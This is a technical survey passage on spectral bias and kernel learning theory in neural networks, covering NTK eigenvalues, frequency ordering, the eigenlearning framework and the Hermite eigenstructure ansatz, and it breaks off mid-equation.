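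The eigenvalue is exactly zero for degrees 3, 5, 7 and so on because of a symmetry in the ReLU function. For any number $t$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(t) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-t) = t$, so in a two-layer network without bias terms, the difference between the outputs at $x$ and $-x$ is a linear function of $x$. A harmonic of degree 3 changes sign between opposite points but is not linear, so the network cannot represent it at any width. The network can still learn a harmonic of degree 4, which has a higher frequency, so this is an exception to the low-frequency-first order. Adding bias terms inside the ReLU breaks the symmetry.

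Cao and colleagues trained a network of 4,096 neurons on 1,000 examples in ten dimensions, with a target made of harmonics of degrees 1, 2 and 4. The errors on these harmonics vanished in that order, even when the higher degrees had larger amplitudes. They also tried three uneven distributions of inputs, including one that placed three quarters of the points on one half of the sphere. The harmonics are not exact eigenfunctions for these distributions, but the networks still learned lower degrees faster.

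### Activations, initial weights and data density

A different activation function can remove the order altogether. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* compares ReLU with the Hat function, which rises from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 and stays there. The theory uses a simplified network with a one-dimensional input, in which neuron $i$ outputs $\sigma(x - i/n)$ and gradient descent adjusts only the output weights. This is linear regression on the neurons' outputs. The learning speeds are the eigenvalues of the matrix with entries

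$$M_{ij} = \int_0^1 \sigma\!\left(x - \tfrac{i}{n}\right)\sigma\!\left(x - \tfrac{j}{n}\right)dx$$

which is the covariance of the neurons' outputs, except that it does not subtract their means.

A ReLU neuron is active at every point beyond its crease, so neighbouring neurons have nearly identical outputs. These outputs add up when the neurons' weights have the same sign and almost cancel when neighbours have opposite weights. Smooth functions therefore have much larger eigenvalues than rapidly oscillating ones. The ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest grows as $n^4$, where $n$ is the number of neurons, so it is of the order of a hundred million for a hundred neurons. Hat neurons of matching width overlap only with their nearest neighbours, so their eigenvalues stay within a fixed ratio of each other however many neurons there are, and all patterns are learned at similar speeds.

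Networks with 8,000 neurons behaved as this theory predicts on the target $\sin x + \sin 3x + \sin 5x$. The ReLU and tanh networks (tanh is a smooth S-shaped function) learned the slow waves first, while the Hat network showed no such order. But the Hat network's initial weights were eight times as large as the others', and larger weights make the hats narrower. In a second experiment, with two inputs, its learning rate was also fifteen times the ReLU network's. These settings may explain part of the difference.

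Initial weights also matter because an untrained network is already a random function with its own frequencies. *How You Start Matters for Generalization* (Ramasinghe, MacDonald and colleagues, 2022) fitted networks with ReLU, Gaussian or sine activations to eight points from a sum of two slow waves. The ReLU networks' curves through the points were smooth at every depth. Deeper Gaussian and sine networks started with more high-frequency content, and after training their curves were more erratic between the points.

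A smooth final function depends on a smooth initial function as well as on the order in which the network learns frequencies. A high-frequency wave in the initial output can survive training if it is zero at every training point, as $\sin(20\pi x)$ is at multiples of 0.1. The wave then adds nothing to the training error, so in the kernel regime gradient descent leaves it unchanged. A preference for low-frequency corrections doesn't remove it, because the network can reach zero training error through those corrections alone. Ramasinghe and colleagues found that even ReLU networks generalised badly if they started with high frequencies. Image classifiers that started this way still reached perfect training accuracy but had lower test accuracy.

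*Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (Basri, Galun and colleagues, 2020) studies how unevenly spread data affect learning speed. As Fridovich-Keil and colleagues summarise the result, networks learn faster where examples are denser, so partway through training the output contains higher frequencies in dense regions than in sparse ones. The gradient flow equation suggests why, since the correction at a point is a sum over examples and a point in a dense region has more of them nearby. Bowman and Montúfar add that, in shallow ReLU networks with a single input, the leading eigenfunctions are low-frequency waves when the data are evenly spread and, more generally, the smoother patterns when they are not. Covariance alone does not determine where a network learns faster, because two datasets can have the same variance but dense regions in different places.

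### Frequency in image classifiers

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues looked for spectral bias in modern image classifiers with two indirect measures. The first extends the MNIST test to ten classes by adding a wave-shaped disturbance to the CIFAR-10 labels. They moved some of each label's probability from the correct class to an even spread over all ten, and the amount varied as a wave in the length of the image's pixel vector. To measure how far a network had fitted the wave, they compared its loss on the clean and disturbed labels of held-out images. Networks fitted slow waves almost immediately. Wider versions of the same architecture fitted a given wave more readily, so extra width weakened the bias.

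The second measure needs no retraining, so it also works on existing ImageNet models. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues blended one held-out image into another of the same or a different class, typically in 50 to 100 equal steps. They recorded the network's class probabilities at each step, then computed what share of the probabilities' frequency content lay above a threshold.

On CIFAR-10, frequencies along paths between classes rose during training, as spectral bias predicts, while those along paths within a class fell. More accurate networks had a wider gap between the two. The gap also widened with longer training, more examples, better data augmentation (altered copies of the training images) and self-distillation, in which a network learns from the outputs of an earlier copy of itself. With Mixup, a form of augmentation that blends pairs of images, light blending widened the gap and raised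 accuracy, while heavy blending narrowed the gap and lowered accuracy.

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues interpret this as a sign that good classifiers separate the classes more cleanly. An accurate network should give the same answer for all pictures of dogs and switch abruptly somewhere between a dog and a truck. Such a function is flat around the examples of each class and steep between them. The steep parts add high frequencies to the function as a whole, even though the flat parts contain fewer.

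Part of the trend within classes may simply follow from differences in accuracy. If a network misclassifies one of two dog images, the path between them has to cross a decision boundary, and more accurate networks make fewer such mistakes. The blended images are also unlike real photographs, so the paths may run through regions where the training data barely constrain the network. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues suggest following paths closer to natural images in future work.

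On ImageNet, the gap again widened during training, but frequencies within classes fell in some architectures and rose slowly in others. ImageNet classes are more varied than CIFAR-10 classes, and in ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, the highest within-class frequencies tended to occur in the most varied classes.

### Principal modes of the dataset

All of these explanations describe a bias toward low frequencies. Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026), in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, argue that the bias is toward the principal modes of the dataset, which happen to be low-frequency waves in the usual examples. Their theory covers extremely wide and deep fully connected networks. In most such networks, two different inputs become either indistinguishable or unrelated after many layers. At one critical setting of the initial weight and bias variances, the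 similarity between the inputs survives.

Combette and colleagues proved that the NTK at this setting becomes proportional to the cosine of the angle between the network's responses to two inputs. If the inputs are not too large, this is approximately the cosine of the angle between the inputs themselves, so the NTK is close to a linear kernel on inputs rescaled to equal length. Each eigenvector of that kernel gives the examples' positions along one principal component of the rescaled inputs, up to scale, if the components are computed without subtracting the mean. In this limit, spectral bias is therefore a form of principal-component bias.

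The paper illustrates the point with a toy dataset. Each example starts as a single number $\tilde{x}$, which a first layer turns into a long list of features $\sin(w_j\tilde{x} + b_j)$. The $w_j$ are random frequencies with mean μ and standard deviation $\sigma_f$, and the $b_j$ are random phases. These are random Fourier features, except that the usual version has μ = 0. With many features, the correlation between two examples a distance Δ apart is

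$$\exp\!\left(-\tfrac12\sigma_f^2\Delta^2\right)\cos(\mu\Delta)$$

The eigenfunctions are still waves. With the bell curve $g(s) = e^{-s^2/2\sigma_f^2}$, the eigenvalue of a wave with frequency ω is proportional to

$$g(\omega-\mu) + g(\omega+\mu)$$

The table shows the eigenvalues for $\sigma_f = 4$, each relative to the largest in its column.

| Frequency ω | Centred features, μ = 0 | Shifted features, μ = 10 |
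|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.088 |
| 10 | 0.044 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.000004 | 0.044 |

With centred features, the model learns the constant part of the target first, but with the shift it learns the wave at frequency 10 about eleven times faster than the constant. The flower-shaped curve in Rahaman et al. has a similar effect because its petals add high-frequency waves to the input coordinates.

This order follows from the eigenvalues, so it is as reliable as the kernel theory behind it. Combette and colleagues tested the link between the NTK and the correlations in finite networks with sine and tanh activations. They found close agreement when the initial weight matrices were orthogonal, which means they rotate their inputs without stretching some directions more than others. With ordinary Gaussian weights, random fluctuations grew with depth and made the agreement worse. The theory does not cover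 ReLU, and it assumes the kernel stays fixed during training. The similarity to the linear kernel also breaks down for large inputs, because the nonlinearity distorts the correlations.

### Flat errors in the Poisson problem

Researchers who use networks to solve physical equations often report that fine details come out worse than coarse ones. Ainslie, Lai and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning*, tested whether this means that networks learn fine details more slowly. Their networks learn to solve the Poisson equation, $-u'' = f$, on a line with $u = 0$ at both ends. The input is the forcing $f$ at 128 grid points, and the output is the solution $u$ at the same points. If the forcing is a sine wave with wavenumber $k$ (the number of half-cycles that fit on the line), the solution is the same wave divided by about $\pi^2k^2$. The equation itself therefore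 makes the correct solutions smoother than the forcings.

The study uses two kinds of training data. Under white forcing, every wave has the same variance. Under smooth forcing, the variance falls with wavenumber $k$ as $k^{-4}$, so the tenth wave has a ten-thousandth of the variance of the first. A single-layer linear model learns at speeds set by the data covariance, so it learns low wavenumbers first under smooth forcing and all wavenumbers at the same speed under white forcing.

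Ainslie and colleagues trained five models. The simplest has one adjustable weight for each of the first 32 sine waves. Two are Fourier neural operators, one with a nonlinearity and one without. Their layers split a signal into waves and apply separate weights to each. The other two are dense networks, which act directly on the grid values. One is linear, and the other uses GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. The table lists their errors at the end of training.

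| Model | Smooth forcing | White forcing |
|---|---|---|
| 32 separate weights | Learns the 32 waves, never the others | Learns the 32 waves, never the others |
| Linear Fourier operator | Uneven error, with a separate speed for each wave | Low error, still falling |
| Nonlinear Fourier operator | Almost flat across high wavenumbers | Almost flat across high wavenumbers |
| Linear dense network | Flat across high wavenumbers | Zero to machine precision |
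| GELU dense network | Flat across high wavenumbers | Flat across high wavenumbers |

An error that is flat across wavenumbers can still look like a failure at high wavenumbers, where the solution is small. Under smooth forcing, the GELU network ended with an error of about 0.000042. The typical amplitude of the correct solution is about 0.00001 at wavenumber 10 and 0.0000006 at wavenumber 20, so the error is about four times the solution at wavenumber 10 and about 65 times at wavenumber 20. Relative error grows as $k^4$ under smooth forcing and as $k^2$ under white forcing because the solution shrinks at those rates. The dense networks also did not take longer to train at higher wavenumbers, since all the waves for which the solution is smaller than the error reached their final error at essentially the same training step.

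The kernel explains the flat shape. Ainslie and colleagues computed it near the end of training, accounting for how their optimiser, Adam, rescales each parameter's update. In the dense networks, the kernel's eigenvectors were indistinguishable from random directions relative to the sine waves, so the error remaining along each slow eigenvector is spread over all wavenumbers. In the linear Fourier operator under smooth forcing, by contrast, each eigenvector is a single sine wave, and learning slows as the wavenumber rises.

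White forcing, which gives every wave the same variance, also shows that the covariance is not the only source of slow learning. The linear dense network learned the operator completely, but the GELU network's error plateaued at a small value. Its slow directions come from interference between examples. A step that corrects the output for one forcing also changes the outputs for others, because all the outputs depend on the same parameters. When Ainslie and colleagues removed these cross-effects from the kernel, almost none of the error remained in slow directions. The measurement covers only the last 100 steps, so it shows where the error left after training lies but does not explain the whole course of learning.

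### Where "low frequencies first" still holds

The Poisson study does not overturn the original experiments on sine waves, because the target's amplitude in those experiments stayed constant or rose with frequency. A shrinking target therefore cannot explain why the network learned the fast waves last. The two studies also use "frequency" differently. Rahaman's experiments concern function frequency, while the wavenumbers in the Poisson problem describe the fineness of detail within one output profile, much like image frequency. The correct map from forcing to solution is linear, so its function frequency is low throughout. The Poisson study does undermine one common kind of evidence, a relative error that grows with frequency on a target whose fine details are faint. To show that a network really learns high frequencies later, researchers need to report the absolute error at each frequency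 throughout training.

Gradient descent fits low frequencies first when the kernel's eigenfunctions resemble waves and their eigenvalues fall with frequency. This order is not built into gradient descent itself. In an example from Ainslie and colleagues, a sum of sine waves with adjustable amplitudes learns every frequency at the same speed when trained on a grid where the waves are uncorrelated. Standard ReLU and tanh networks meet the condition on the kernel when their inputs are a few coordinates spread fairly evenly, and experiments by Cao and colleagues suggest that moderate unevenness does not destroy it. The evidence for photographs is narrower, since it comes from particular waves in the labels and from straight paths between images.

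Ramasinghe and colleagues proved that under gradient flow, for practically any network, the speed at which the output's content at a given frequency changes tends to zero as the frequency goes to infinity. This is because training changes the output at any moment by a weighted sum of kernel functions, one for each example, and the frequency content of any such sum eventually fades as frequency increases. But the theorem does not give the frequency above which learning must be slow. Below that frequency, a network can learn higher frequencies before lower ones, as it does with the shifted Fourier features.

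## How does data covariance set the difficulty of nonlinear functions?

In the kernel regime, the kernel's eigenvalues determine how many examples and how much training time a network needs to learn a function. For many common kernels, these eigenvalues can be approximated from the covariance of the inputs, even for highly nonlinear functions.

### From eigenvalues to test error

A very wide network trained to zero error learns the same function as kernel regression with its NTK, apart from the effect of its random initial output. Kernel ridge regression, the general version, finds the function that minimises the squared error on $n$ training examples plus a penalty equal to the ridge $r$ times the function's squared size. A component of strength $v$ along an eigenfunction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ adds $v^2/\lambda$ to the squared size, so a component of a given strength adds more when its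 eigenvalue is small. With $r = 0$, the method finds the function of smallest size that fits the examples exactly.

Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, describe the outcome through a quantity they call learnability. Take an eigenfunction $\varphi_i$, scaled so that its mean square is 1, and use it as the target. Fit the model to $n$ examples, multiply its output by $\varphi_i$ and average the product over all inputs. The result, averaged over training sets, is the learnability $L_i$. It is the share of the eigenfunction that the model typically recovers, which is 0 without any examples and approaches 1 as they accumulate. Its approximate value is

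$$L_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \kappa}, \qquad \text{where } \kappa \text{ solves} \quad n = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa} + \frac{r}{\kappa}$$

The number κ acts as a soft threshold that falls as the training set grows. The model recovers 91% of an eigenfunction whose eigenvalue is 10κ, half of one whose eigenvalue is κ, and 9% of one whose eigenvalue is κ/10.

Now let the target be a sum of eigenfunctions with coefficients $v_i$, and let the labels contain noise of variance $\varepsilon^2$. The expected squared error on new, equally noisy labels is

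$$E = \frac{n}{n - \sum_i L_i^2}\left(\sum_i (1-L_i)^2 v_i^2 + \varepsilon^2\right)$$

The bracket contains the parts of the target that the model has not recovered, plus the noise. The factor in front of the bracket is greater than 1 because the model also fits the noise and the unrecovered parts as if they belonged to eigenfunctions it can learn.

Sollich derived an early form of this equation in 2001. In *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (2020), Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan used methods from statistical physics to calculate average learning curves (test error against the number of examples) for modern kernels. They developed the theory further in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2020). Simon and colleagues reached equivalent formulas with simpler algebra by assuming that the eigenfunctions'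 values behave like independent Gaussian random numbers. That assumption is false for real data, but the formulas still closely predicted the test error of kernel regression on two-class tasks from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They also worked for trained ReLU networks 500 neurons wide, and in one experiment for networks as narrow as 20.

### A fixed budget of learnability

Simon and colleagues proved, without any approximation, that the learnabilities of all the eigenfunctions sum to $n$ when the ridge is zero. A kernel that learns some eigenfunctions better must therefore learn others worse. Raising one eigenvalue can only increase the learnability of its own eigenfunction and reduce that of the others.

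The parity function, which is the product of $d$ numbers that are each 1 or −1, shows how severe this limit can be. A rotation-invariant kernel gives two input vectors the same similarity after both are rotated together. For such a kernel and odd $d$, parity has the smallest eigenvalue in a group of $2^{d-1}$ eigenfunctions, so its learnability with $n$ training examples is at most $n/2^{d-1}$. When $d = 21$, 100,000 examples recover less than 10% of the function.

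The budget also explains why more data can make predictions worse. Suppose a kernel has 100 equal eigenvalues and no others, the target has variance 1 and the ridge is zero. With 50 examples, every learnability is 0.5 and the expected error is 0.5. With 90 examples, the error falls to 0.1. But if the labels contain noise of variance 0.1, the error is 0.7 with 50 examples, 1.1 with 90 and 0.2 with 200. Near 100 examples, the model has just enough freedom to fit every noisy label, and fitting them distorts the whole function. Canatar and colleagues found such a peak on MNIST and CIFAR-10 after adding noise to the labels, and showed that a larger ridge suppresses it.

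Even one training example can increase a model's error. For many kernels, the constant function has by far the largest eigenvalue, so a model trained on one example predicts nearly the same value everywhere. If the target averages zero, this roughly doubles the expected squared error compared with predicting zero.

A task's difficulty depends on both the kernel's eigenvalues and how the target's coefficients are spread across the eigenfunctions. Canatar and colleagues used the NTK of a two-layer network to compare two MNIST tasks, telling 0s from 1s and telling 8s from 9s. The eigenvalues were very similar for the two sets of images, but the labels of the 0s and 1s were concentrated in the leading eigenfunctions, and the test error on that task fell faster with the number of examples. Canatar and colleagues call this match between the target and the leading eigenfunctions task-model alignment.

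Training time also affects the threshold κ. Because early stopping acts much like a ridge, Simon and colleagues treat $n/r$ as the training time. Early in training, κ is about the reciprocal of that time, and a larger training set makes little difference. Later, κ reaches the minimum that the number of examples allows, and further training makes little difference. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the error curves for different training-set sizes likewise overlapped at first and then separated.

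### The Hermite eigenstructure ansatz

These equations require the kernel's eigenvalues on the data. The standard method is to compute the kernel between thousands of examples and diagonalise the resulting matrix numerically, which gives the eigenvalues but doesn't show why they have those values.

Any kernel is an inner product between lists of features computed from two inputs. Its eigenfunctions are the principal components of those features, taken without subtracting the mean, and its eigenvalues are the variances along them. The covariance of the features depends on the covariance of the inputs. If the data are isotropic and the kernel is rotation-invariant, then by symmetry all functions of the same polynomial degree have the same eigenvalue, and learning degree $k$ in $d$ dimensions takes on the order of $d^k$ examples. A small colour photograph with 3,072 pixel values has about 4.7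 million independent quadratic functions, so on isotropic data the quadratic part of a target would take millions of examples to learn.

Real photographs are far from isotropic. In *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) measured an effective dimension of about 9 for CIFAR-5m, a set of more than five million synthetic images modelled on CIFAR-10. Effective dimension here means the square of the sum of the variances divided by the sum of their squares, which equals $d$ for isotropic data.

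Their formula for anisotropic data uses Hermite polynomials. For a standard Gaussian variable $z$, with mean 0 and variance 1, the first few are

$$1, \qquad z, \qquad \frac{z^2-1}{\sqrt2}, \qquad \frac{z^3-3z}{\sqrt6}$$

The normalized Hermite polynomials of a standard Gaussian variable each have mean square 1 and are uncorrelated with one another. For data with several principal components, let $z_i$ be the position along component $i$ divided by its standard deviation. Multiplying Hermite polynomials in different $z_i$ gives functions of several directions, such as $z_1z_2$.

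A rotation-invariant kernel, restricted to inputs of equal length, is a power series in their inner product:

$$K(x,x') = \sum_{\ell=0}^{\infty} \frac{c_\ell}{\ell!}\,(x\cdot x')^\ell$$

The Hermite eigenstructure ansatz is the proposal that the kernel's eigenfunctions are approximately these products of Hermite polynomials. If a product has degree $a_i$ in direction $i$, and the data have variance $\gamma_i$ in that direction, its eigenvalue is approximately

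$$\lambda = c_{a_1+\cdots+a_d}\;\gamma_1^{a_1}\gamma_2^{a_2}\cdots\gamma_d^{a_d}$$

The kernel contributes only a coefficient that depends on the polynomial's total degree. This coefficient multiplies the data's variance along each direction in the polynomial, raised to the power with which that direction appears.

A Gaussian kernel with a single input shows where the formula comes from. Written with $\sigma^2$ for its width, the kernel is $\exp(-(x-x')^2/2\sigma^2)$. If the variance γ of the input is much smaller than $\sigma^2$, the kernel's features are approximately

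$$1, \qquad \frac{x}{\sigma}, \qquad \frac{x^2}{\sqrt2\,\sigma^2}, \qquad \frac{x^3}{\sqrt6\,\sigma^3}, \quad \ldots$$

Each feature is much smaller than the one before it, so the first principal component is almost exactly the constant feature, with eigenvalue 1, and the second is $x/\sigma$, with eigenvalue $\gamma/\sigma^2$. The feature containing $x^2$ overlaps with the constant because $x^2$ is never negative. Subtracting the overlap leaves a multiple of $x^2 - \gamma$, which is the second Hermite polynomial. Since $x^2$ has variance $2\gamma^2$ for Gaussian data, the eigenvalue of this component is $2\gamma^2/(2\sigma^4) = (\gamma/\sigma^2)^2$. Each further degree multiplies the eigenvalue by another factor of $\gamma/\sigma^2$.

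Karkada and colleagues proved that the ansatz becomes exact for Gaussian data in the limit of a very wide Gaussian kernel, and also in the limit where the coefficients $c_\ell$ of a power-series kernel fall off very quickly. For other data, the ansatz needs to be tested.

### When a cubic is as easy as a straight line

Suppose Gaussian data have variance 1 in direction 1 and 0.01 in direction 2, and the kernel is Gaussian with $\sigma^2 = 10$. The coefficient $c_\ell$ is then $10^{-\ell}$, apart from a factor of about 0.9 that all the eigenvalues share. Karkada and colleagues also derived the exact eigenvalues for this kernel. The last two columns compare each function with the linear function of direction 2.

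| Function | Eigenvalue by the ansatz | Relative size, ansatz | Relative size, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in direction 1 | 0.1 | 100 | 84 |
| Quadratic in direction 1 | 0.01 | 10 | 7.1 |
| Cubic in direction 1 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.59 |
| Linear in direction 2 | 0.001 | 1 | 1 |
| Product $z_1z_2$ | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.084 |
| Quadratic in direction 2 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

According to the ansatz, a quadratic function of the first direction has ten times the eigenvalue of a linear function of the second, and a cubic function of the first has the same eigenvalue as that linear function. With a ridge of 0.1, recovering 90% of the quadratic takes about 100 examples, compared with about 1,000 for the linear function. A simple function of a low-variance direction can therefore be harder to learn than a more complex function of a high-variance one. The exact eigenvalue of the quadratic is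 still much larger than that of the linear function, but the cubic's is somewhat smaller.

This fits with spectral bias. All the functions in the table have mean square 1, so a linear function needs a slope of 10 in a direction where the inputs have a standard deviation of 0.1. That makes it much steeper than the quadratic and cubic in direction 1, which have typical slopes of 1.4 and 1.7, even though its degree is lower.

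The ranking also depends on the kernel. In this example, the quadratic has the larger eigenvalue only while $\sigma^2$ is below 100. At $\sigma^2 = 1000$, the linear function of direction 2 has ten times the eigenvalue of the quadratic, because with a very wide kernel each extra degree affects the eigenvalue more than the difference in variance does. Whitening would remove the difference in variance, so degree alone would determine the order.

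### How many examples anisotropy saves

Wortsman and Loureiro (2025), in *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data*, independently found the same products of variances. For Gaussian data and polynomial kernels, they proved that each eigenvalue lies between two constant multiples of the corresponding product, whatever the number of dimensions. They then studied how the required number of examples grows with $d$ when the variance of the $j$-th component is proportional to $j^{-\alpha}$ and the variances sum to 1. The data are isotropic when $\alpha = 0$.

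For α between 0 and 1, learning a quadratic function of the highest-variance direction takes slightly more than $d^{2(1-\alpha)}$ examples, compared with slightly more than $d^2$ on isotropic data. With 1,000 dimensions and $\alpha = 0.5$, that is roughly a thousand examples instead of a million. A quadratic function of the lowest-variance direction takes about $d^2$ examples for every α in this range, so anisotropy doesn't make it easier to learn. In simulations with 100 dimensions and $\alpha = 0.9$, the error on a cubic function of the highest-variance direction approached zero, while the error on the same function of the lowest-variance direction levelled off at the same level as on isotropic data.

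Wortsman and Loureiro's conclusion that anisotropy can only help depends on the scaling and on ignoring constant factors. When the variances add up to 1 and α is below 1, the smallest variance is about $(1-\alpha)/d$ for large $d$, which shrinks at the same rate as the isotropic value of $1/d$. At $\alpha = 0.9$, however, it is ten times smaller than the isotropic value, and the eigenvalue of a quadratic function in that direction is a hundred times smaller. With a finite dataset, that difference can determine whether the model learns the function at all.

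Their result on test error also concerns a kernel built directly from Hermite polynomials. In *Learning between the peaks*, Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro (2026) extended it to ordinary polynomial kernels of the inner product. They proved that the test-error equations hold for these kernels on power-law data, and that the product formula for the eigenvalues becomes exact as the effective dimension grows. They still treat the Hermite form of the eigenfunctions as a conjecture.

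Rizzi and colleagues also worked out how strongly a target must favour the high-variance directions to be learned from fewer examples. They let the target's coefficients shrink as a power of the directions' ranks. If the power is above one half, the model begins to learn the degree-$m$ part with about $d^{m(1-\alpha)}$ examples. If it is below one half, most of the target lies in the many low-variance directions, and the degree-$m$ part still takes about $d^m$ examples.

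### Predicted learning curves for photographs

Karkada and colleagues first tested the ansatz by comparing its predicted eigenvalues and eigenfunctions with those of numerically diagonalised kernels. They used synthetic Gaussian data and three image datasets, with a Gaussian kernel for CIFAR-5m, a Laplace kernel for SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and the NTK of a ReLU network for ImageNet reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. The Laplace kernel resembles the Gaussian but has a sharp peak where the two inputs are equal. The predictions matched the numerical results well in every case.

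They then put the predicted eigenvalues into the test-error equations. This requires the covariance matrix, the kernel's coefficients $c_\ell$ and the target's coefficients on the Hermite polynomials, which are known in advance if the target is itself a chosen Hermite polynomial. For such targets on ImageNet, the method predicted how many examples would bring the squared error below 0.5, including the constant factors that asymptotic theories do not specify. On CIFAR-5m, treating the data as isotropic gave clearly wrong learning curves.

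For real labels, Karkada and colleagues had to estimate the target's coefficients from 80,000 labelled images, in tasks such as separating vehicles from animals in CIFAR-5m and even digits from odd ones in SVHN. Because photographs are not exactly Gaussian, the Hermite polynomials overlap slightly on them, and simple estimates count the same part of the target more than once. They removed the overlaps one polynomial at a time, starting with the lowest degrees, and the resulting coefficients predicted learning curves accurately.

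The method therefore does not predict from a few labels how well a model will learn a new task. Karkada and colleagues acknowledge that finding every coefficient is as hard as learning the task itself. But the same coefficients work for every rotation-invariant kernel, so the method can predict how the learning curve changes with the kernel without refitting the target. It also links a task's difficulty to particular polynomials and variances, which diagonalising a kernel matrix does not do.

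### Conditions for the ansatz

The derivation requires $c_{\ell+1}\gamma_1$ to be much smaller than $c_\ell$, where $\gamma_1$ is the largest variance. For a Gaussian kernel, this means the kernel's width σ must be large compared with the spread of the data. On synthetic data with a largest variance of 0.83, the predictions became inaccurate once σ fell to about 1.

The Laplace kernel and the ReLU NTK also require a high effective dimension. The ansatz uses only the kernel's values between inputs of equal length, and Gaussian inputs have nearly equal lengths only if many directions contribute to them. Karkada and colleagues found that an effective dimension of about 20 was usually enough. The Gaussian kernel does not have this requirement because it is smooth where the two inputs coincide, so the two-direction example above is valid even though its effective dimension is about 1.

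This condition affects how widely the image results apply. Before using the Laplace kernel and the NTK, Karkada and colleagues partly whitened the images and rescaled each one to the same length, which raised the effective dimension to about 21 for SVHN and 40 for ImageNet. With the Laplace kernel and real labels, the learning-curve predictions failed without the rescaling. The Gaussian kernel's eigenvalues on CIFAR-5m matched the predictions without either step.

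The data must also be close enough to Gaussian for the theory to hold. Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on four datasets using the same Gaussian kernel. Its predictions were most accurate for CIFAR-10, followed by SVHN, MNIST and a table of mushroom characteristics. The leading principal components became visibly less Gaussian in the same order. The theory thus worked better for more complex images, probably because each component mixes many loosely related pixels. Even for the mushroom data, the predicted order of the eigenvalues was roughly right, though the values were wrong. Researchers have no agreed measure of how Gaussian a dataset must be, so the only reliable check for a new dataset is to compare the prediction with a numerical diagonalisation.

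The formula also assumes a rotation-invariant kernel, which fully connected networks have at infinite width. It does not apply to architectures that treat input directions unequally, such as convolutional networks.

### Training time in feature-learning networks

The ansatz concerns fixed kernels, but Karkada and colleagues also tested whether its eigenvalues predict how networks learn when their features change. They trained ReLU networks with three layers of weights and 8,192 neurons in each hidden layer, using new examples at every step. Each network learned a single Hermite polynomial, on either Gaussian data or CIFAR-5m, and they measured how long the squared error took to fall to 0.1. In a separate check, the first-layer weights grew mainly along the input directions that appeared in the target, so these networks were learning features.

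The time taken to learn each polynomial was proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$, where $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. When Karkada and colleagues rescaled the networks' outputs to put them in the kernel regime, the times were proportional to $\lambda^{-1}$, as kernel theory predicts. A function with a hundredth of the eigenvalue therefore takes a hundred times as long to learn in the kernel regime but only about ten times as long with feature learning. Changing the width, depth, learning rate, batch size or data covariance did not change the exponent of one half. With even stronger feature learning, the exponent fell to about 0.4, although Karkada and colleagues suspect that this value depends on the training settings.

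Linear networks have the same two exponents. A linear target with variance 1 along a component of variance λ has a weight of $1/\sqrt\lambda$, so the correlation between input and output is $\sqrt\lambda$. The learning time is proportional to $1/\lambda$ in a one-layer model and, up to a logarithmic factor, to $1/\sqrt\lambda$ in a two-layer network that starts from small weights. The ReLU networks may speed up for the same reason, since their layers also grow together, but the experiments do not test this.

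Training on one polynomial at a time also leaves out interactions between the parts of a target. After a network has adapted its features to an easy part, it may learn a related hard part more easily than that part's eigenvalue implies. This is one way feature learning can outperform kernel methods.

### Bounds that do not assume Gaussian data

Lavie and Ringel (2024), in *Demystifying Spectral Bias on Real-World Data*, train on the real dataset but evaluate the result on an idealised distribution that shares the kernel's symmetries, such as points spread evenly over a sphere. This avoids modelling the real data, and the symmetry makes the eigenfunctions and eigenvalues much easier to find. They define cross-dataset learnability as the trained model's component along an eigenfunction φ divided by the target's component along φ, both measured on the idealised distribution, so it equals 1 when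 learning is perfect.

When the target is φ itself, scaled to mean square 1 on the idealised distribution, their main theorem reduces to

$$L \le \frac{\lambda n}{r}\,\overline{\varphi^2}$$

where λ is the idealised eigenvalue and $\overline{\varphi^2}$ is the mean square of φ on the real training inputs. To reach a learnability of 0.9, the model needs at least $0.9\,r/(\lambda\,\overline{\varphi^2})$ examples.

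Covariance affects the minimum number of examples through the mean square of φ. Suppose φ is a linear function of one coordinate, which has variance 1 on the idealised distribution but 0.01 in the real data. The minimum is then a hundred times what it would be if the real variance were 1. The Hermite ansatz gives the same factor for a linear function, but this argument does not assume that the data are Gaussian.

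Testing a model on a different distribution can reveal that it has learned something other than the intended function. Lavie and Ringel again use parity as an example. If the number of inputs is even and they are always equal in the training data, their product is always 1. A model that has learned only to output 1 makes no errors on this data, but it has not learned parity. Testing it on evenly spread inputs makes this obvious. For the same reason, low cross-dataset learnability does not always mean high error on the real data.

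Lavie and Ringel derive upper and lower limits on the real error, which depend on the ratio between each input's probability in the real data and its probability in the idealised distribution. Photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, so for them these ratios are likely to be so extreme that the limits are too loose to be informative. The learnability bound also grows in proportion to $n$ and excludes nothing once it exceeds 1, so it is most useful for ruling out what a model could learn from a small dataset. In Lavie and Ringel's experiments, the minimum sample sizes correlated well with the numbers of examples that models needed on real datasets.

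## Which decision boundaries can a given architecture learn?

Convolutional networks, to which the Hermite ansatz does not apply, can fail on tasks that a linear model solves easily.

Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, showed this with artificial grey images of 32 by 32 pixels. They chose a direction $v$ of length 1 in the space of 1,024 pixel values and built each image from its label $y$, which is 1 or −1:

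$$x = y\,v + w$$

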